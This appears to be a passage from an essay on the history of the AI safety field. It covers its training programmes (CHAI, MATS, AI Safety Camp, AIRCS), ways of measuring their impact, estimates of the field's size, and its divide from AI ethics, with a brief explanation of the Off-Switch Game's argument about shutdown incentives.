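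Many more people now work on such questions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted 2,874 papers purely on AI safety at twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. The total is approximate because they selected papers using keywords and a language model. The December 2016 workshop had 29 papers, though it lasted a single day and the later count covers six years of full conferences. Roytburg and Miller credit *Concrete Problems* with turning the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda, and connect its side-effects problem to the paperclip machine.

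## Training programmes for students of computer science

By 2016 computer science students had safety problems to work on, but they still could not easily find a professor to supervise them. In *Interested in AI Alignment?*, Andrew Critch of MIRI recalled that two years earlier it had been hard to find tenured academics willing to supervise a student's alignment work. More were now willing, but nobody had decades of experience to pass on, and Critch could mentor only a few people himself. He offered to find a sympathetic supervisor for anyone admitted to the University of California, Berkeley, and relied on the university's admissions process to select promising students.

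Money was becoming easier to find than people. Open Philanthropy had made AI safety a focus area, and MIRI's donors gave so much in 2017 that the institute spent about $3.75 million the next year instead of the planned $2.8 million. The largest share of the extra spending went on recruiting, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). MIRI's mathematics workshops could introduce a student to an open problem in a week, but could not teach anyone to train neural networks or fund five years of research.

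### A research centre at Berkeley

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell already had grants from FLI, DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust, but he had plans for most of that money and would not have announced a centre without much more. Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and build careers in it, and that a well-funded group at a leading university would establish the subject as part of machine learning. It gave even odds that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

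In 2021 the Open Philanthropy Project renewed its support for CHAI with almost $12 million over another five years. According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, it had given CHAI more than $17.1 million by June 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds had together given about $900,000.

Students enter through Berkeley's ordinary graduate admissions, and CHAI does not review applications or give feedback on them. By September 2020 the centre had about 25 doctoral students and nine faculty investigators, according to *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020). Students did research under a supervisor, attended two weekly seminars and could take graduate courses on safety, one of which Russell taught with colleagues from philosophy and economics. They valued informal contact with one another and with the rest of Berkeley's AI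 laboratory more.

CHAI also gave students a research programme whose papers mainstream AI conferences would publish. Russell proposed that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences instead of having a fixed goal of its own. It should start out unsure what these preferences are and learn about them from what people do. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), the doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three Berkeley professors applied this idea to the shutdown problem.

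Suppose a robot thinks that a plan is equally likely to bring its owner a benefit of 10 or a harm of 8. Going ahead is worth 1 on average (half of 10 minus half of 8), and switching itself off is worth 0. But if the robot waits, and its owner switches it off whenever the plan is harmful, the average is 5. This gives the robot a reason to let its owner switch it off. That reason disappears if the robot is certain that it knows what its owner wants, and Russell acknowledged that a robot with bad starting assumptions could become certain and be wrong.

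People at MIRI had conjectured that two programs with limited computing power could cooperate the way the FairBots do, but had struggled to write a proof that would pass peer review. Critch developed such a proof at MIRI, continued the work at CHAI, and published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

Some of CHAI's graduates became supervisors, which was the most direct remedy for the shortage. By 2020 Dorsa Sadigh was teaching at Stanford, Jaime Fisac was starting at Princeton, and Hadfield-Menell had accepted a post at MIT. As far as CHAI knew, no major university had previously hired anyone because of a job talk about misaligned AI. Fisac's interest began with a course that Russell taught in 2016, which is some evidence that Russell's teaching changed his direction. Sadigh's connection was looser, because she belonged to another professor's laboratory and came to CHAI through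 a joint project. Russell judged that 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers since July 2016, and 12 of Fisac's 21, were directly relevant to CHAI's goals.

Other graduates took more general jobs. Of the five people whose moves CHAI (2021) announced together, two became professors, one began a master's degree, one joined the self-driving car company Cruise and one joined Google Research. People can work on safety at such companies, but a university cannot keep its graduates working on the subject a donor wanted them to study.

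CHAI's main limitation was its size. Only six doctoral students joined in autumn 2020, which was a record, and a doctorate takes about five years. Internships let it reach more people. After passing a programming test and interviews, an intern now spends 12 to 16 weeks on a project with a mentor and earns $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 a month remotely. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes a grant of $500,000 over two years for the interns' stipends, software and computing.

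### Fellowships for doctoral students

Open Philanthropy began to support individual doctoral students in 2018, so a student no longer had to be at Berkeley. It chose seven from more than 180 applicants, at a cost of about $1.245 million over five years (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2018). It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of research. By 2021 the fellowship offered a stipend of $40,000 a year and paid tuition and fees for up to five years, according to a notice sent to a mailing list for women in machine learning (Bergal, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2021).

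The number of applicants rose much faster than the number of places. Open Philanthropy chose ten students from more than 380 applicants in 2020 and four from 397 in 2021. It chose eleven more in 2022, the latest class on its list. Over the five classes, it committed about $8.7 million to 40 students, or a little under $220,000 each.

The fellowship funded students but could not provide professors who knew the subject. Its effect on careers is hard to judge, because it accepted students who already had a doctoral place and even those who already had funding. Most of them would have finished a doctorate in machine learning anyway, but the fellowship could change their choice of topic and the peers they had while working on it. Open Philanthropy took only four people from 397 one year, which suggests that it was short of candidates it wanted rather than money, though it may have had other reasons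 for a small class.

### A camp run by volunteers

The AI Safety Camp, which also began in 2018, was for people who might not want a doctorate or might not be able to get a place. Its volunteer organisers wrote in *AI Safety Research Camp* that it would let people find out whether research suited them without committing years to a degree. They planned a small trial on Gran Canaria in April, three months of online preparation, and then an in-person camp that summer.

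Participants in AI Safety Camp work in a team with a research mentor for several weeks and write up their findings. Most left the camp with work they could show an employer, whereas MIRI's mathematics workshops had seldom asked newcomers to finish anything. In a survey for Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, 14 of 20 former participants said they had listed their camp project on later applications. The camp was also cheap, with proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year.

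The fourth AI Safety Camp had 32 participants and the ninth had 130, not counting the people who led the research. The number of experienced leaders probably did not grow as fast. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists 23 team members on one project about how neural networks predict numerical data over time, and whoever led it cannot have had much time for each of them.

AI Safety Camp also had trouble with money. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers warned that they might have to stop. One former participant replied that the camp was clearly worth continuing at its cost. They thought its projects were weaker than those of MATS, a later and better-funded programme, but that its participants were more junior. The camp went on to run a tenth edition.

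### MIRI's workshops for programmers

MIRI wanted to hire about ten researchers in 2018 and 2019 for new work it was keeping private. Much of this work involved building software, so MIRI needed programmers as well as mathematicians. It and CFAR set up AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California. The workshops lasted four days or slightly longer, and MIRI paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, many participants came from functional programming, a style of programming that builds software out of mathematical functions.

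Participants in the mathematics workshops had spent most of their time on open problems. The AIRCS staff instead taught techniques for clear thinking, discussed when powerful AI might arrive and what the technical difficulties were, and helped participants decide whether and how to contribute. This fitted Muehlhauser's observation in 2013 that people made little progress on MIRI's problems unless they were thinking about the purpose of those problems.

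MIRI gained one full-time researcher and four interns from eight workshops in 2018, and about ten others had good prospects of joining within a year. Several more participants went to other safety organisations. If each workshop had about 15 participants, as later ones did, MIRI made one immediate full-time hire from roughly 120 people. But by the end of 2019 its research team had grown by eight in two years, and MIRI (2019) wrote that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS. MIRI also spent $54,000 in 2018 on grants for two people to retrain for safety research. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit.

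Some applicants found the workshops uncomfortable because they were closely tied to hiring. In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur described doing a paid two-day programming project for MIRI, then flying to California for a workshop that was both a course and a job interview. Arthur understood one group exercise as asking participants to be as honest as possible about their feelings in front of people who were deciding whether to offer an internship. MIRI turned Arthur down about half a week after the workshop.

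MIRI's recruiter called this a poor description of the exercise but agreed that the dual role was awkward, and confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter. Anna Salamon of CFAR added that the workshop was only partly a recruiting programme, and that the organisers hoped participants would pursue many different safety careers. Arthur was still glad to have gone, and another commenter thought that most participants minded the situation less.

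The last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, and the pandemic ended plans for ten in 2020. MIRI scaled back its private research at the end of that year, about three years after it began recruiting programmers for that work.

### MATS

By late 2021 AI companies and new research groups employed enough safety researchers for a programme to recruit mentors from among them. MATS, which started then, pairs each fellow with a working researcher for a project of about three months, much as CHAI does with its interns. Like the camp, it is open to people without a doctorate, but it pays its fellows. Its mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and independent groups such as Redwood Research.

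MATS's *Summer 2026* announced the organisation's largest programme so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. According to MATS, each fellow received $15,000, a computing budget of $12,000, housing, meals and a research manager. Stipends and computing alone would have come to about $3.2 million if every fellow had used the full computing budget. About three-quarters of fellows usually stay on for a paid extension of six to twelve months. In autumn 2026 MATS moved to three programmes a year.

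When MATS invited applications for that summer, it said it had supported more than 500 researchers since 2021. It reported that about 80% of its alumni were working directly on AI safety or security, and that about 10% had helped to found an organisation or research team. Later in 2026, MATS put the first share at 75% for people who had taken part before that year, and counted more than 215 publications. The 80% and 75% figures may cover different categories of work, so the difference need not indicate a decline.

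Not everyone who finishes a fellowship goes straight into a job. Christopher Clay looked up more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. At two of the nine, ERA and the Talos Network, the share was around 30%.

A few people move into making AI more capable. In a survey of its early alumni, MATS found three who said they were working on capabilities. Two of them were at Anthropic helping with pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, and one of the two also did alignment work. MATS reported that only 46% of the alumni it invited had answered the main survey. People who had left the field may have been less likely to reply.

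### Why counting alumni is not enough

Even a complete and accurate list of alumni jobs would overstate what a programme achieved, because some of those people would have entered the field without it. The effect of the programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Here is an invented example of two programmes with 100 graduates each:

| | Selective fellowship | Introductory course |
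|---|---|---|
| Graduates who now work in AI safety | 75 | 30 |
| Those who would have done so anyway | 65 | 5 |
| Extra researchers | 10 | 25 |

The fellowship has the better record of jobs, but the course has added more people to the field. A selective programme is especially likely to look good in this way, since it picks applicants who already have the skills and motivation to succeed. (It may still make them better researchers, which this calculation ignores.)

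A programme's effect also depends on the number of vacancies. If a graduate gets a laboratory's only vacancy ahead of an equally good candidate, the laboratory has no more researchers than it would have had anyway. MATS's analysis of its alumni surveys found that former fellows credited it mainly with professional connections and a stronger CV, and mentioned skills less often. Connections can help an employer find a better candidate, but they can also just help one good candidate beat another. MATS treated the survey results as an upper bound on its effect, because more engaged alumni were more likely to respond.

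BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, estimates in its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* that only 18 of the 342 people it accepted were already working on AI safety. Comparing this with the number working on it later avoids crediting the course with those 18. The correction is partial because the other 324 had all applied to study alignment, and some were probably already on their way into the field.

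In its study of the AI Safety Camp, Arb Research traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth to sixth camps. It looked for anyone who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting the camp project and work that followed from it. It then excluded anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, on the assumption that they might well have moved into safety without help. It also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 of 249 replied.

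| Evidence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Also had no earlier research experience in the area | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Said in the survey that the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four, if the camp changed nobody who ignored the survey | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Arb Research settled on 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. It estimated that the camp spent about $12,000 to $30,000 for each additional researcher, though with less likely combinations of cost and success the figure could be as low as $6,000 or as high as $60,000. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for people learning to do safety research averaged $53,000 a year.

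The drop from 21 people to eight shows how much a simple count can overstate the camp's effect. Even the figure of eight is a judgement about what would have happened without the camp, since Arb had no comparison group of similar people who had missed it. Everyone Arb studied had been interested enough to apply, and some of the eight might have entered the field anyway. On the other hand, the camp may have redirected a few of the experienced people whom Arb removed from the count. The cost estimates also combine success rates from earlier, smaller camps with budgets the organisers proposed for larger ones.

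Arb was also not a complete outsider. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and one of Arb's co-founders, Gavin Leech, was a former participant. Arb used him as its example of a typical researcher the camp had produced. It did publish the unflattering numbers along with the others, and said it could not assess the quality of anyone's research. Despite these limits, its estimate is much better evidence of a training programme's effect than a list of alumni jobs.

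### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the best recent estimate of the field's size, puts it at about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. The same author had estimated 300 and 100 for 2022, so on these figures the technical side doubled in three years and the rest grew fivefold. Nate Soares counted fewer than five people in mid-2014, though he used a much narrower definition.

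*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) lists known organisations, estimates how many full-time workers on AI safety each had, and adds up the results. This method misses organisations that the author has not heard of, and when readers named some, the author agreed to add them. It also requires many small decisions about who counts. In the discussion of the paper, the author cut the figure for the research group Epoch from ten to four. One reader insisted that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had well under ten researchers who focused on safety, and others questioned the counts for the Cambridge institutes and FLI. Such decisions are harder inside a large AI company, where one person's work may make a model both safer and more useful.

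MATS's figures allow a rough check on the estimate of 1,100. If 80% of its roughly 500 alumni work in AI safety or security, then about 400 people, more than a third of the estimated total, came through one programme that was only about four years old. The dates and definitions do not match exactly, and MATS may have trained a large part of the field. But the share is high enough to suggest that the estimate is too low, or that MATS counts jobs the estimate leaves out.

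## Personal ties, insiders and the divide from AI ethics

In August 2015 the Open Philanthropy Project, then still part of GiveWell, explained why it had added money to FLI's grants competition, and ended with a list of its staff's personal ties to the people involved. Two of the proposals came from MIRI. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, shared a house with Helen Toner and Ben Hoffman, research analysts at GiveWell. His predecessor at MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser, had also become a GiveWell analyst.

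Another analyst, Nick Beckstead, helped decide on the grant. He had worked at FHI and was still a research associate there, and five applicants had similar links to it. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had submitted two proposals. His friend and former colleague Daniel Dewey had done much of the work of running the competition. One applicant had long donated to GiveWell, and another was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy.

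Open Philanthropy gave these as examples of its ties to grant recipients. The examples involve at most eleven of the 37 awards, and it mentioned other ties that it considered more minor.

### Why a small field is full of friends

A year earlier, by Soares's count, fewer than five people had been working full-time on alignment. Anyone who could judge a proposal about superintelligence had probably worked with the applicant, or at least argued with them. The field's recruiting methods were also meant to build friendships. The Singularity Institute's visiting fellows lived together, and MIRI hired people it had got to know at its workshops. A funder could have insisted on reviewers without such ties, but most of those reviewers would have been new to the subject.

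Personal ties between funders and applicants create an obvious risk of favouritism. Even without favouritism, an applicant who has dinner with a funder's staff can learn what they want and answer their doubts in person, while a stranger has only a written proposal. People who live and work together may also come to make the same mistakes. There is no sign that any friend of Open Philanthropy's staff won a grant unfairly, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the rejected proposals were confidential.

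The main safeguard was that FLI's panel, not Open Philanthropy, ranked the proposals. But Open Philanthropy's representatives evaluated some of the proposals at the meeting where the panel made its final decisions. Open Philanthropy did not report that Beckstead or anyone else had stepped aside when a friend's proposal came up. Publishing the list let readers discount Open Philanthropy's judgment, but only after it had made the grant. Friendship did not stop Hoffman from publicly criticising Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI two years later.

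Some insiders think the field should pay more attention to personal trust. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash discussed three people who had left a safety organisation for work that seemed likely to speed up AI. casebash argued that such moves damage trust and make the former employer harder to fund, however good its research, so organisations should take more care over whom they hire. This is a reasonable worry for a group whose staff learn a lot about advanced AI. But an employer that selects for shared values will also turn away some of the people most likely to notice if those values, or the plans based on them, are wrong.

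### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Shazeda Ahmed first noticed the AI safety community as a graduate student at Berkeley, where its members kept turning up at AI events and seemed close-knit. In 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the community large sums through his FTX Future Fund, Ahmed and several colleagues at Princeton University decided to study it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the community develops and maintains itself. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe.

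They examine four kinds of activity: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, they describe an imaginary computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a student group, finds the forums, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. The student joins a company that builds language models and reads the forums' research in the evenings.

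Ahmed and colleagues concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had merged into a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Its recruiting and research strengthen each other. In the early years, for example, MIRI found collaborators through LessWrong, which also published their work on decision theory. A prize can do the same by paying newcomers to work on a question that insiders have chosen. Ahmed and colleagues expect members to keep influencing the AI debate because they now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. They want outsiders to understand how the community combines moral convictions with factual claims before relying on those claims.

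In a discussion published in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said some computer science professors had used FTX money to take a semester off teaching and had thought of it as an ordinary grant. A philosopher had asked Ahmed whether the community had a custom of disclosing such funding, as researchers paid by tobacco companies are expected to do. Ahmed answered that the community had "a hard opposite" and described forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism.

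Insiders seem to have been more open with each other and with donors than with people they hoped to reach. Open Philanthropy was unusually frank in its list of friends and housemates, but the group that offered Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel to olympiad organisers had not approached them as effective altruists.

The study covers only one community, so it cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Bioethics also had fellowships, courses and a few generous foundations, according to Muehlhauser's history of the field. The study's own publication process was a little closed, too. It appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* whose contributors had reviewed one another's papers, according to co-editor Jenna Burrell. Many of the papers had been hard to publish elsewhere, and her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said earlier reviewers had objected to the papers' criticism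 of the research community.

### What people in the field replied

When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the few comments were mostly about the formatting, and none discussed the findings. One reader found the introduction hard to read and could not identify its main point.

The fullest reply came from Kevin Frazier, a law professor who directed a centre on law and AI risk. Frazier (2024) argued in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the community's members come from many countries and professions, so critics cannot easily dismiss it as "insular and exclusive". Some members build AI for a living and would lose from strict rules. But Frazier counts almost anyone with serious worries about AI as a member, including people who have never described themselves that way. Ahmed and colleagues were writing about a smaller group that shares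 forums, funders and career advice, and that group can be insular even if many outsiders have similar worries.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) offers better evidence that insiders do not all think alike. It summarises interviews with 17 people in the field and finds them more divided than an outsider might expect. A handful thought that safety researchers spend too much time debating how their work will help. But everyone interviewed accepted, to some degree, that AI could threaten human existence, so the interviews could not show disagreement about whether the danger is real. They show disagreement about what to do, as did MIRI's argument with its allies in 2013.

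Other insiders have accepted part of the criticism. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* points out that recruiters want more people to work on the problem, which gives them a reason to favour persuasive arguments, even weak ones. Many people who run student groups and retreats are not experts in AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field escaped some of academia's bad habits by building its own institutions, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. Sandberg's history of FHI supports the point about bad habits, since academic funders had little interest in FHI's questions. One strength universities could have offered was sceptical referees with no personal connection to the researchers. MIRI had few of these until Open Philanthropy paid for some in 2016.

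### The charge about transhumanism

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which appeared in the same special issue as Ahmed's paper. The acronym stands for transhumanism, the wish to use technology to go beyond human limits, and six related movements: extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

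Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, the racism, sexism and other prejudices of that tradition remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and its leaders talk about "safety" to avoid accountability for present harms. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly, instead of one system meant to know everything.

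Torres spent ten years in these movements and worked on AI safety. In the discussion with Hendrix, Torres said that almost all the people who had imagined the movements' future were white men at elite universities like Oxford and in Silicon Valley. In their writings, they hardly ever ask what Indigenous, Muslim, feminist or disabled people might want from the future. Torres also objected to the term "existential risk". Under its users' definition, the human species could survive in good health and still suffer an existential catastrophe if it never became something greater.

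Much of this history is right. FHI's first major project was on human enhancement, and the Singularity Institute originally meant to build a superintelligence. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The early field also drew on a narrow group of people. Only three of the 35 researchers at MIRI's 2013 workshops were women.

These origins probably influenced the choice of problems too. FLI's 2015 competition gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI became far more capable, and a study of biased lending software would have had difficulty meeting that criterion. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called fairness and privacy urgent but left them to others.

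The charge is weaker as an objection to the fear itself. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which is also critical of the field's culture, traces the worry to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned that increasingly capable machines might dominate people. The paperclip argument also doesn't depend on wanting to replace humanity, since a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips is just as bad for someone who wants people to stay as they are. The field's origins help explain why its founders worked on this danger before others, but they don't show whether the danger is real.

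Torres conceded that many employees of the leading AI companies, including some of Torres's friends at DeepMind, reject these ideologies or have never noticed them. The founders' beliefs are therefore limited evidence of what today's researchers believe. The concession does not weaken Torres's separate complaint that the people most afraid of AGI helped start the race to build it. By Torres's account, Yudkowsky played an important part in getting DeepMind founded and funded, and Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI.

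### Two groups with different starting points

FLI's open letter of January 2015 had attracted people with very different worries. Its letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, divided them. Some of the most deeply felt criticism, according to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's harm to society. They thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and ignored the damage companies were already doing. Many of these critics belonged to AI ethics, the field that studies bias, privacy, accountability and other effects of systems already in use.

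AI safety and AI ethics had never had much in common. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces research on fair machine learning to concerns about biased data. ProPublica's investigation into racial inequality in software that courts used for pretrial detention decisions spurred it further. Safety researchers typically ask how a machine can learn what people want when it starts out uncertain, while fairness researchers ask how a system's benefits and mistakes fall on different groups.

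In the court example, a safety researcher might check whether the software does what the judges intend. A fairness researcher would check whether it wrongly labels Black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones, which it could do even while working as the judges intended. Dean and colleagues add that some definitions of fairness are incompatible, so somebody has to choose between them. A machine that is good at learning preferences does not remove that choice, because the defendants and the judges may want different things.

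Critics of AI safety also argue that attention to distant catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI harms today. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The timing suggests a connection, but a company short of money might have cut those teams anyway. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) replies that the conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings, including the idea that the fields must share a fixed pool of attention. On this view, both fields would do better to oppose the people who want to speed AI up.

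### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They kept a paper if it matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and a language model also judged it relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 researchers.

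| Keywords the paper matched | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 researchers with at least two of these papers. In 83.1% of collaborations, both researchers were from the same field. The figure would have been about 50% if researchers had chosen their co-authors without regard to subject. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the field labels at random.

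The two groups therefore do write separately, but the 83.1% is easy to overinterpret. Two people who write a paper together both take on its label, so co-authors will tend to look alike in any subject. Judging whether this gap is unusually wide would require the same figure for other pairs of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics. Roytburg and Miller describe the figure as covering people who work exclusively on one side, but by their own count 51% of the researchers in the network had some work on both, so the 83.1% must include many people who are not pure specialists.

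Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the two fields, and they conclude that the exchange depends on a few people and could easily break down. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration arises because a few people write papers with a great many others. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether researchers read and borrow from the other field's work, so ideas may cross the divide more often than co-authorship suggests.

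### The case that the field is broader

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, dispute the field's founding story. They think tying AI safety to existential risk puts off researchers who want safe AI for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and gives people who doubt that risk a reason to resist safety measures. To find out what safety researchers work on, they searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed the references to and from eleven influential papers. They screened almost 2,800 papers and kept 383.

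Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example a classifier that fails because some of its training data are mislabelled. The next largest dealt with the difficulty of monitoring what a system is doing. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behaviour", included some of the work closest to MIRI's interests, such as how to build an agent that accepts correction. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering that people already apply to aircraft, medicines and computer networks.

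The review shows that a large technical literature on reliable AI owes little to Bostrom or Yudkowsky, but it is less informative about the community that Ahmed studied. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians were calling methods "robust" long before concern about superintelligence arose. As they acknowledge, they also left out the web forums and most unpublished papers, where much of the early field's work appeared.

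The early estimates of the field's size had the opposite bias, because they counted only people who worried about superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should be defined to include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. If grantmakers accepted this definition, a fairness researcher would have a good claim to a safety grant.

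### Proposals for shared norms and wider participation

Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests, such as one that requires a chatbot both to resist attempts to trick it into breaking its rules and to treat different groups fairly. They also want joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields, and research that combines the two fields' methods. For example, safety researchers' tools for looking inside a neural network could help ethicists find the source of a bias, and ethicists' methods for involving the public in design could help decide whose values a system should learn. They did not test any of these proposals.

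The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI runs a conference meant to unite the two fields. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the conference's 2026 meeting. Researchers with a technical background collaborated across disciplines significantly less than those in governance or social research. One interviewee said the safety groups had "money and presence" at the meeting, and another said that attempts to connect the two sides "didn't quite work this year". People who attend such a conference are probably keener than most to work with the other field, so technical researchers elsewhere may collaborate even less.

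Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles for safety research, with a scoring scheme that journals, funders and laboratories could use. One principle is that somebody independent should check important claims, which matters especially in a field where reviewers and applicants may be friends. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none backed its main claim by citing an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system. The sample is small and only Navaie scored it, but Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with such a check is unlikely to be above about 28%.

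There is no evidence yet that the code would make research more reliable. In a separate trial on eight papers, raters mostly agreed on the scores, which shows only that people can apply the scheme consistently. Navaie has planned further tests and a larger sample. Getting laboratories to adopt the code is also difficult, because a laboratory that accepts outside checks on its own bears the cost and delay while its competitors publish freely. A funder or major conference would therefore probably need to require it.

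Wider participation also costs money. In Bo and colleagues' survey, researchers of every background wanted to do more studies with human participants, and named lack of time and funding as the biggest obstacles. One interviewee abandoned a planned experiment on how people work with AI, which would have cost about $300,000, after losing a grant. Another estimated that a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000.
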